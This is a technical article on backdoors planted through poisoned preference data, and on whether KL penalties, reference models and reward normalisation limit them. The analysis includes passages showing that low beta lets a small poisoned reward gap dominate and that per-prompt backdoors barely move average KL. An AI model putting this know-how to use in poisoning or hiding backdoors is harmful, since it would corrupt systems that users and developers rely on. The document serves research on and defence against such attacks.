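# KL penalties and reference models in preference-data backdoor experiments

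## What are a preference-data backdoor, a KL penalty and a reference model?

A preference-data backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a language model by corrupting some of the comparisons that teach it what people prefer. The model behaves normally until a prompt contains a certain word or feature, called the trigger, and then it produces what the attacker wanted. Developers who train on preference comparisons usually keep the model close to an earlier saved version, called the reference model. They usually do this with a penalty on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty limits how far both clean and corrupted preference data can move the model, so the result of a backdoor experiment depends partly on how strong a penalty the experimenters chose.

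### From base model to preference training

Training begins with a base model, a network that the developer has taught to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. A base model only continues text, so it may well follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). The second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, after which it answers questions. In the third stage, preference training, people compare responses to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of response more likely. This is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

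InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is the textbook case. By Lambert's account, it used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used roughly a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, then added a short stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of such training, and several labs now train specialist models and distil them into one model.

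An outsider can tamper with training data wherever a developer collects it from people it cannot vouch for, and preference training needs many people. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that RLHF may deliberately draw its data from a large number of human participants. Some of them are paid annotators, and *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) identifies the outsourcing of annotation as the opening for an attack. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, mentions workers from data work platforms who help with "preference selection".

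Ordinary users supply data too. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists users and crowd workers among its sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. The model began to flatter its users, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the flattery, with the votes a likely contributor. The case involved no attacker or trigger, but it shows that users' votes can shape a deployed model.

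What an attacker can do depends on their role. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and marks one of the model's two responses as better. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) assumes only a user who writes prompts and votes on responses. In both cases the model writes the responses, and the attacker influences them only through the prompt.

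### Comparisons and the reward model

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs a rule that connects people's choices with some underlying quality. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. It assigns each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number, the reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

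where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. With no gap the choice is a coin toss; a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Nobody can observe these rewards directly, so the developer trains a reward model, $r_\phi$, to estimate them ($\phi$ stands for its parameters). It is often a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training lowers the average, over all comparisons in the dataset, of

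$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. Suppose the reward model already places the better response 2 points ahead. An honest label then adds a loss of 0.13 and a reversed label a loss of 2.13, so the reversed label pulls much harder on the parameters. If the reversed labels occur only where the prompt contains a trigger, the reward model can fit both groups at once by learning that the trigger inverts the ordering.

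Malicious labels are harder to detect because honest people also disagree, so a single odd label is poor evidence of malice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) compared their own choices among four samples of positive text with those of their hired labellers. The choices matched 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

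### The KL penalty

Once the reward model exists, it scores responses that the language model generates, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. In this role the language model is the policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The algorithm in most of the older work is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its objective as

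$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and responses $y$ from the policy $\pi_\theta$, whose parameters are $\theta$. In the second term $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen checkpoint. It is usually the SFT model, from which the policy itself also starts, though Lambert notes that an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint can serve. The KL coefficient $\beta$, or beta, sets the price of departure: a larger value holds the policy closer to the reference. The divergence itself is

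$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

i.e., the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities on the policy's own responses. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A real model has far too many possible responses to sum over, so the training code samples some and subtracts beta times the log-ratio from the reward of each.

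Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If the policy moves to an even split, the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats. The reward model scores B at 1 and A at 0. The table shows the whole objective at two settings of beta.

| Policy's probability of B | KL from reference (nats) | Objective, beta = 0.1 | Objective, beta = 1 |
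|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (same as reference) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 0.72 | −0.86 |
| 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.77 | −1.23 |

At beta 0.1, the best policy gives B almost every time. At beta 1, it gives B about 23% of the time, not far above where it started. The calculation is the same whether B's reward came from honest annotators or an attacker, but it does depend on how rare B was to begin with. A policy that always gives B has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the reference here, but the divergence would be 13.8 nats if the reference gave B once in a million times.

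The KL coefficient, beta, is an input to training that doesn't fully determine how far the policy moves from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different divergences. Measured KL therefore refers to the divergence a finished run reached. A tight setting allows little departure from the reference, and a loose setting allows much.

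Researchers adopted the KL penalty for reasons unrelated to security. Ziegler and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, used it to keep the policy's output varied and within the range where the reward model was valid. In their text-continuation tasks, they also used it to keep the writing coherent and on topic, since they had asked the labellers to judge only style. The reward model's valid range is limited because it is trained on responses from the SFT model, so its scores are unreliable on text unlike those responses. Without a constraint, a policy trained to maximize the scores will learn to produce text that the reward model overrates. Lambert calls this over-optimization, and its symptoms include repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters. Rafailov and colleagues also cite the reward model's accuracy, along with the need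 to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Even Rando and Tramèr, who study poisoning, describe the penalty as a guard against that collapse.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about how best to understand the KL penalty. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) says that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood" and recasts the whole objective as Bayesian inference. Lambert describes KL distance from a reference model as the most popular form of restraint in RLHF as of 2026.

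### Direct preference optimization

PPO is laborious, because it needs a separate reward model and constant sampling from the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with both. It rests on a formula for the policy that maximises the PPO objective, from which one can write the reward as beta times a log-ratio plus a term common to all responses to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so the common term cancels, and what remains is a loss in the policy alone:

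$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

Here $h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the log-ratio for a response $y$. It is positive when the policy makes that response more likely than the reference does. The other symbols mean the same as in the reward model and the PPO objective, except that $D$ now holds comparisons. Each step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. The reference is again the SFT model if one is available. Otherwise, Rafailov and colleagues first fit a reference to the chosen responses in the preference data.

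In the two-response example, suppose an annotator prefers B. When the policy has moved from 10% to 50% B, the log-ratio is 1.61 for B and −0.59 for A, a gap of 2.2 nats. At beta 1, that gap corresponds to 90% confidence in the annotator's choice. At beta 0.1, it corresponds to only 55%, and the gap would have to reach 22 nats to give 90%. In theory, a lower DPO beta therefore lets the same labels move the policy further. A run of a few epochs (passes through the data) may stop long before the policy moves that far, which is one reason to be careful about equating beta in DPO with beta in PPO. Another is that DPO compares log-ratios only on responses in the dataset and never computes the KL divergence. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the two methods as equivalent only under certain conditions.

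### Triggers, rates and measures of success

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. A backdoor is a type of data poisoning that makes the model perform a behaviour chosen by the adversary on inputs that follow a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a fixed string, as in Rando and Tramèr, or a semantic feature such as the prompt's topic. Pathmanathan and colleagues also study poisoning without a trigger, in which the attacker tries to make the model worse overall by reversing labels without changing the prompts.

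The poisoning rate is the share of a given dataset that the attacker has altered, so its meaning depends on the dataset. Rando and Tramèr, like Pathmanathan and colleagues, poison the "harmless" portion of Anthropic's public preference data, which has 42,537 comparisons, so a rate of 0.5% means about 212 of them. In a dataset the size of Tülu 3's, 0.5% would be about 5,000 comparisons, and 212 would be about 0.02%. Hillel and colleagues define their poisoning ratio slightly differently, as poisoned examples relative to ordinary ones.

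Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the trained model shows the attacker's behaviour, but not every study reports it. Rando and Tramèr generate responses to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compare the scores a clean reward model gives them. Pathmanathan and colleagues do much the same on 200 prompts and add ratings from GPT-4. Hillel and colleagues count the outputs that a judge model labels as poisoned, but for their multiple-choice tests they define success as a shift in probability towards the poisoned option.

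These measures can give different results. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes models that learned through DPO to rank the attacker's response above the alternative but produced the behaviour less often on new prompts. A success rate should therefore be based on what the model generates.

### Two routes into the policy

Transfer is the passage of a backdoor from preference data into the policy, and it works differently under each method. Under PPO, the corrupted comparisons first train the reward model to score the attacker's behaviour highly when the trigger is present, and the policy then learns that behaviour from the reward model. For the second step to work, the trigger must appear among the prompts used in reinforcement learning (Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts), and the policy must produce the bad behaviour often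 enough for the reward to reinforce it. The KL penalty acts only in this second step. According to Lambert, reward models mostly have no constraint beyond their ordinary loss, so beta cannot keep a backdoor out of the reward model and can only affect how much of it reaches the policy. Rando and Tramèr found the first step much easier than the second.

Under DPO, the poisoned data affects the model in one step. The corrupted pair already contains the attacker's preferred response, and training directly raises that response's probability. The loss that uses the bad label also includes beta and the reference model. Real pipelines can combine the routes, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers poison that enters at the SFT, DPO and reward-model stages of a single run.

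The penalty may limit a backdoor, since it is partly meant to limit the exploitation of reward errors and a poisoned reward is one such error. But its designers had accidental errors in mind. Experimenters also may not set the penalty as production developers do. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a DPO beta of 0.1 for most of their runs, and Rando and Tramèr adjusted their KL coefficient to stop their models from producing useless text. Neither group was trying to copy the settings of a deployed model.

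## How far can a poisoned reward move a policy at a given penalty?

The objective that PPO maximises has an exact solution. If training worked perfectly, one could calculate how far a poisoned reward would move the policy using three quantities: the KL coefficient, the reward gap between harmful and harmless answers, and the probability that the reference model already gives to a harmful answer.

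### The optimal policy

For a single prompt $x$, let $J(\pi)$ stand for the PPO objective, i.e., average reward minus beta times KL divergence. The policy that maximises it multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

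Dividing by $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substitute this into $J$, and the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second contains a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is highest at $\pi = \pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues give this proof for any reward function, including one learned from corrupted comparisons. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. There, the reward minus beta times the log-ratio is the same for every response at the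 optimum, so shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing.

For any two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, $Z$ cancels as well. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the result as

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

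The log-odds between two responses thus shift by the reward gap divided by beta. A reward model that scored all harmful answers alike would therefore leave their relative proportions the same as in the reference, whatever the value of beta, so we can treat them as a single response.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model answers a triggered prompt harmfully 0.1% of the time, and the poisoned reward model scores harmful answers 1 point above harmless ones. The odds of a harmful answer start at 1 to 999, and training multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table also covers a reference model that answers the prompt harmfully 20% of the time. The KL figures are for the triggered prompt alone.

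| KL coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Harmful answers, from 0.1% | KL (nats) | Harmful answers, from 20% | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.001 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 2.7% | 0.06 | 88% | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 96% | 6.4 | over 99.9% | 1.61 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | nearly 100% | 6.9 | nearly 100% | 1.61 |

When the reference model gives the rewarded kind of answer 0.1% of the time, the same poisoned reward has almost no visible effect at a beta of 0.3 and succeeds almost completely at 0.1. The two kinds of answer become equally likely when beta equals the reward gap divided by the log-ratio of their reference probabilities, which here is 1/ln(999), or about 0.14. If the reference model starts at 20% instead, they become equally likely at a beta of 0.72. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this rule in a small simulation with two high-scoring regions, one more likely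 under the reference model and the other with a higher reward. They predicted that the optimum would switch to the rarer region at a beta of about 0.132, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

A large beta gives much less protection when the reference model already answers harmfully a fifth of the time. Even at beta 1, the rate of harmful answers doubles. A policy that always answered harmfully would be only 1.6 nats from this reference. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the same weakness in reinforcement learning generally. In its experiments, a larger beta sharply reduced measured KL, but a policy can still collapse onto a narrow set of responses with little KL penalty if the reference already produces them.

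The penalty's effect is also gradual. For any positive beta and finite reward, the optimal probability of a harmful answer lies strictly between 0 and 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a mathematical model of training on noisy rewards. Without a KL term, bad answers either disappear or become the only answers, depending on how reliable the reward is. Any positive beta produces a balance between these extremes. That balance can still be bad, since KL regularization "merely opposes this pressure" from the reward (*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

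Whether a given beta is safe depends on the reward gap, because the two enter the formula only as a ratio. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that scaling both by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The table describes a single round of training from a fixed reference, and a second round that starts from an updated reference can shift the odds again.

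### Why average KL can hide a backdoor

The full objective averages over prompts, but each prompt's optimum is independent of the others. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this fact in its proof of the optimal-policy formula. In the ideal solution, then, a triggered prompt gets the same distribution of answers whether triggers appear in half of the training prompts or in one of ten thousand.

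Rarity does make the backdoor hard to see in measured KL, which is an average over prompts. At beta 0.1, starting from 0.1%, the divergence on a triggered prompt is

$$0.957 \times \ln\frac{0.957}{0.001} + 0.043 \times \ln\frac{0.043}{0.999} \approx 6.4 \text{ nats}$$

If 5% of prompts contain the trigger and the policy doesn't move on the others, the average KL divergence across all prompts is 0.32 nats. If only 0.5% contain it, the average is 0.03 nats. A policy that answered every triggered prompt harmfully would raise that only to 0.035 nats.

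A real policy also moves on ordinary prompts, because the developer is training it to, and a contribution of 0.03 nats could easily be hidden by the differences that Ziegler and colleagues saw between random seeds. Some developers adjust beta during training to hold the average KL near a target, but this doesn't help much either, because the ordinary prompts largely determine beta and the triggered ones have little effect on it.

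The same arithmetic applies to rare behaviour on a single prompt. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a policy that copies the reference except that, with a small probability $\alpha$, it gives one particular response. If the reference gives that response with a much smaller probability $q$, the KL divergence is roughly $\alpha \log(\alpha/q)$. For example, if the reference gives the response once in a million samples and the policy gives it once in a hundred, the KL divergence is only about 0.09 nats.

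Kwa and colleagues studied accidental reward errors. They proved that if a reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores are more common than any exponential decay would allow, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference. If the reward is light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the average reward. They sampled scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found them mostly consistent with light tails.

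That is reassuring about accidental errors, but it is little evidence about backdoors, which don't need extreme scores. In the worked example, a reward gap of only 1 point produces harmful answers 96% of the time at beta 0.1. An attacker wants a high rate of bad answers on a few prompts and doesn't need a high average reward.

A KL penalty is more effective against text that is very improbable under the reference model. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model scored highly, and the best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. Producing it 1% of the time would give the policy a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference, for a tiny gain in reward. A fluent harmful answer is far more probable than such a sequence, so the penalty does much less to prevent it.

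### How much poisoned data would it take?

The worked example used a reward gap of 1, but an attacker has to create the gap through preference labels. The optimal-policy formula gives the required gap as beta times the desired shift in log-odds. Raising the rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 96% takes a shift of 10, so the gap must be 1 at beta 0.1, 3 at beta 0.3 and 10 at beta 1.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, reward gaps of 1, 3 and 10 mean that annotators prefer the harmful answer in 73%, 95% and 99.995% of triggered comparisons. If the reward model matched the label frequencies exactly, the attacker could succeed at beta 0.1 despite a fair number of honest labels on triggered prompts, but at beta 1 would need nearly all of those labels to favor the harmful answer. If the attacker supplies all the triggered comparisons, every label favors the harmful answer and the ordinary reward loss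 keeps increasing the gap. Its final size then depends on how the developer trains the reward model.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, turn this into a bound on the number of poisoned comparisons. Their attacker adds comparisons to a clean dataset of $n$ comparisons so that the trained policy ends up close to a target policy $\pi^\dagger$. For RLHF with a KL penalty and single-turn responses, they prove that some successful attack needs no more than the order of

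$$\frac{\beta^2\,\big(\mathrm{KL}[\pi^\dagger \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] - \varepsilon\big)^2}{s^2\,\|\Gamma\|^2} + \frac{n}{s^4}$$

added comparisons. Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance for missing the target, measured in KL. The number $s$ is small if the clean comparisons barely cover some direction in the space of response features, and $\Gamma$ is the remaining difference in average features between the target and the policy that the attack produces.

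Doubling beta quadruples the first term, as does doubling the target's distance from the reference when $\varepsilon$ is small. This fits the worked example, where the reward that the attacker must create grows in proportion to beta. The second term doesn't contain beta. Nika and colleagues assume that each response's feature vector has length at most 1. With 4,096 features, as in Llama-2-7B, $s$ can't exceed about 0.001, so the second term is more than a trillion times the size of the clean dataset. The theorem therefore gives no useful estimate for a model of that size, with or without the beta-squared term.

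A corollary gives a more manageable figure for an attack that hits the target exactly. Ignoring rounding, it is

$$\frac{\lambda\,\|\omega\|^2 + 2n\,\|\omega\|}{0.28}$$

where $\omega$ contains the reward parameters that the attacker needs and $\lambda$ is the weight of a term that discourages large parameters when the developer trains the reward model. Because $\omega$ grows in proportion to beta, this bound grows roughly linearly with beta when the clean dataset is large, and with its square when there is no clean data.

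Both results are upper bounds on the number of comparisons an attacker needs, so they can't show that training is robust. Nika and colleagues count the comparisons used by one successful attack, and a cleverer attack might need far fewer. When a larger beta raises the bound, their attack needs more comparisons, but this doesn't prove that every attack does. Proving robustness would take a lower bound, which they don't prove for RLHF. Such a bound would give a number of comparisons below which no attack succeeds, much as privacy guarantees can limit the effect of a few altered records.

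### The bounds for DPO

For DPO, Nika and colleagues do prove a lower bound. If $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the parameters of the target and the reference, and $\varepsilon$ is now a squared distance between parameters, the attacker needs at least about

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\,\big(\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\| - \sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)^2 - n$$

comparisons. Beta doesn't appear. The protection comes from $\lambda$, which here is the weight of an extra term that holds the parameters close to those of the reference. The standard DPO loss has no such term, and without it the lower bound falls below zero. Their upper bound for DPO does contain beta, in the factor $n\beta + \lambda$, so the sufficient number of comparisons in that construction rises with both beta and the size of the clean dataset. When there is no clean dataset, they obtain upper and lower bounds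 of the same form, though for different values of $\varepsilon$.

By comparing the lower bound for DPO with the upper bound for RLHF, they prove that DPO requires at least $\kappa$ times as many poisoned comparisons as RLHF, where $\kappa$ increases with the distance between the target's parameters and the reference's. They conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference.

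The theorem is vacuous when the clean dataset is too large, because the lower bound for DPO is then zero or less. This limit on dataset size seems restrictive, although Nika and colleagues consider it unrestrictive because an attacker's target usually differs a lot from the reference. In their setting, a log-odds shift of 10 requires a parameter distance of at least 5. At a distance of 5, with $\lambda$ equal to 1 and a negligible $\varepsilon$, the bound is vacuous for a clean dataset of more than about 90 comparisons. For the 42,537 comparisons in the "harmless" portion of Anthropic's data, the distance would have to exceed 109 for the bound to be positive. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that DPO is safer in practice.

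The assumptions are also far from ordinary training. The policies are log-linear, meaning that a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for the prompt. The reward is a weighted sum of features too. The attacker knows the whole training environment and can find a pair of responses with any desired difference in features. Such an attacker is stronger than a real annotator, but a neural network gives an attacker options that a log-linear model doesn't, so the results aren't necessarily pessimistic.

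Their definition of success also fits backdoors poorly. It requires the trained policy to be within a certain distance of the target, on average over prompts. Suppose the target differs from the clean policy only on the 0.5% of prompts that contain a trigger. The average distance between the two policies is then at most 0.01, so with a tolerance of 0.01 the clean policy would meet the definition without any poisoning.

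### Flipping existing labels

An attacker who can only reverse existing labels has fewer options than one who can write new comparisons. For log-linear DPO, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that reaching a target policy exactly takes at least $\|g\|/(2\beta)$ reversed labels, where $g$ is the gradient of the clean loss at that policy. For a fixed $g$, a larger beta lowers this minimum because each reversed label has a stronger effect on the gradient. But the clean loss also contains beta, so $g$ normally changes with it, and the bound doesn't settle whether a larger beta makes poisoning harder or easier overall.

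Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, derive upper and lower bounds on the minimum cost of steering a reward model to a chosen target by changing labels. The bounds don't contain the KL coefficient. The coefficient matters only indirectly, because when it is larger, the attacker must aim for larger reward gaps to obtain the same policy. Their language-model experiments all used DPO with a coefficient of 0.1, so they don't show how the cost changes with the penalty.

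### What the ideal solution leaves out

The optimal-policy formula describes the best possible policy, which training would reach only if it ran to completion. Real runs stop early, and they can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. Suppose 5% of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement-learning prompts had contained a trigger, and the policy had answered each of these once, with a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer. One pass through the data would then produce about 1.6 harmful answers on average, with a 21% chance of none. With triggers in 0.5% of prompts, the chance of none would be 86%, so the policy would probably never receive the poisoned reward during that pass, even though the optimal policy is the same in both cases. If the policy instead started with a 20% chance of a harmful answer, it would receive the reward about 31 times, even with triggers in only 0.5% of prompts.

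In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that training can be slow even with exact gradients, which remove any sampling problem. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward's variance under the starting policy. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In the worked example, the variance on a triggered prompt is 0.001 when harmful answers start at 0.1% and 0.16 when they start at 20%. If all training prompts contained the trigger and other factors were equal, the minimum time would be about five times as long from the lower start. With mixed prompts, the theorem is less informative about the backdoor because it uses the average variance over the whole training set.

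The formula also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies that choose each token based only on the one before it. With eight base models and a beta of 0.02, the trained policies produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time on average, but concentrated on a small subset of the valid outputs. They ended much further from the target distribution than other policies of the same kind. Large language models are far more flexible, so the effect may be smaller for them. If it did occur with a backdoor, the policy might show the attacker's behaviour reliably but in fewer forms than the formula predicts.

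DPO can depart from the formula for a different reason. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* constructs a case in which the policy that minimises the DPO loss isn't the best policy for the penalised reward. In a three-response example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), how often each pair of responses appears determines whether DPO moves the policy in the desired direction, in the opposite direction or not at all. The share of poisoned comparisons may well affect the policy DPO produces, even though the share of triggered prompts has no effect on the ideal PPO solution.

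The reward gap is probably the largest uncertainty. A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, so when it scores new responses, it may give the full poisoned bonus to some harmful answers and only part of it to others. Small differences in the gap matter a great deal near the tipping point. With a beta of 0.1 and a starting rate of 0.1%, the policy gives harmful answers 96% of the time if the gap is 1, but only 13% of the time if the gap is 0.5.

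## When do two KL coefficients impose the same constraint?

The KL coefficient, beta, is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving beta, so a coefficient of 0.1 in one study can impose a tighter constraint than 0.3 in another if their reward scales differ.

### The scale of the reward

In practice, reward models score on different scales, although in theory the Bradley-Terry model fixes the units, so that a gap of 1 means annotators prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts and trained reward models of three sizes on the same comparisons. On validation data, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.66 for the model with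 1 billion parameters, 1.36 for 2.8 billion and 1.91 for 6.9 billion. All the PPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, which was about 40% larger relative to the spread of the reward for the 2.8-billion model than for the 6.9-billion one. The comparison is rough because the spread includes differences between prompts, which don't affect the optimal policy.

Many implementations rescale the reward before PPO uses it. Subtracting the mean alone changes nothing, since only differences between rewards matter, but dividing by the standard deviation changes how much of the original reward offsets one nat of KL. PPO-max, the recipe in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), normalises and clips the rewards using their running mean and variance before adding the KL penalty.

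Suppose a poisoned reward model scores a harmless answer to a triggered prompt at 1 and a harmful one at 4, and the reference model answers harmfully 0.1% of the time. The reward model's scores have an overall mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the ideal result at a beta of 0.3 and the beta needed for harmful answers 96% of the time.

| Reward that PPO receives | Harmless | Harmful | Gap | Harmful answers at beta 0.3 | Beta for 96% harmful |
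|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 | 4 | 3 | 96% | 0.3 |
| Doubled | 2 | 8 | 6 | over 99.9% | 0.6 |
| Normalised | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 13% | 0.15 |
| Normalised, then clipped to between −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.05 |

Clipping also caps the gap, which changing beta cannot do. With these limits no attacker can create a gap above 2, so at beta 0.3 the harmful rate can't exceed 44%. At beta 0.1 the cap is useless, because a gap of 2 is more than enough for the attack to succeed.

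Whitening is a similar operation applied later. The code Huang and colleagues describe divides per-token rewards by their standard deviation within a batch. Those rewards already include the KL penalty, so the division scales the penalty and the reward model's score equally and preserves their ratio. The code then adds the batch mean back without dividing it, which in effect adds a small positive or negative constant to every token's reward. This may be why whitening led to shorter summaries in their experiments.

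### Summed over a response or averaged per token

The KL divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, but some code and papers use the average per token. If the code averages only the KL term, a coefficient of 0.1 on a 300-token response is equivalent to 0.00033 on the sum. If the code also divides the reward term by the length, the ratio of the KL term to the reward term doesn't change.

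Reported divergences need the same conversion. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, summed over summaries of at most 53 tokens, or at least 0.9 and 1.6 nats per token. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) reports a run at 0.83 nats per token, which is lower per token but would total about 250 nats over a 300-token response.

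Averaging over tokens also makes a backdoor's KL look small. The model may choose between refusing and complying within the first few tokens. In the earlier worked example, the backdoor required 6.4 nats on a triggered prompt, which would average about 0.02 nats per token over 300 tokens.

### Estimators and where the code puts them

Training code estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common formulas. Let $r$ be the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. Then

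$$K_1 = -\log r, \qquad K_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

K1 is the plain log-ratio. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. Both average to the true KL divergence, but they can affect the policy very differently, depending on whether the code subtracts them from the reward or adds them to the loss.

A change in the policy's parameters affects the average KL estimate by changing both the estimate for each response and how often the policy produces that response. A penalty in the loss captures only the first effect, and a penalty in the reward captures only the second. For K1, the first effect averages to zero because probabilities always add up to 1. K1 therefore gives the correct gradient when it is in the reward, but gives no penalty on average when it is in the loss, whatever the value of beta.

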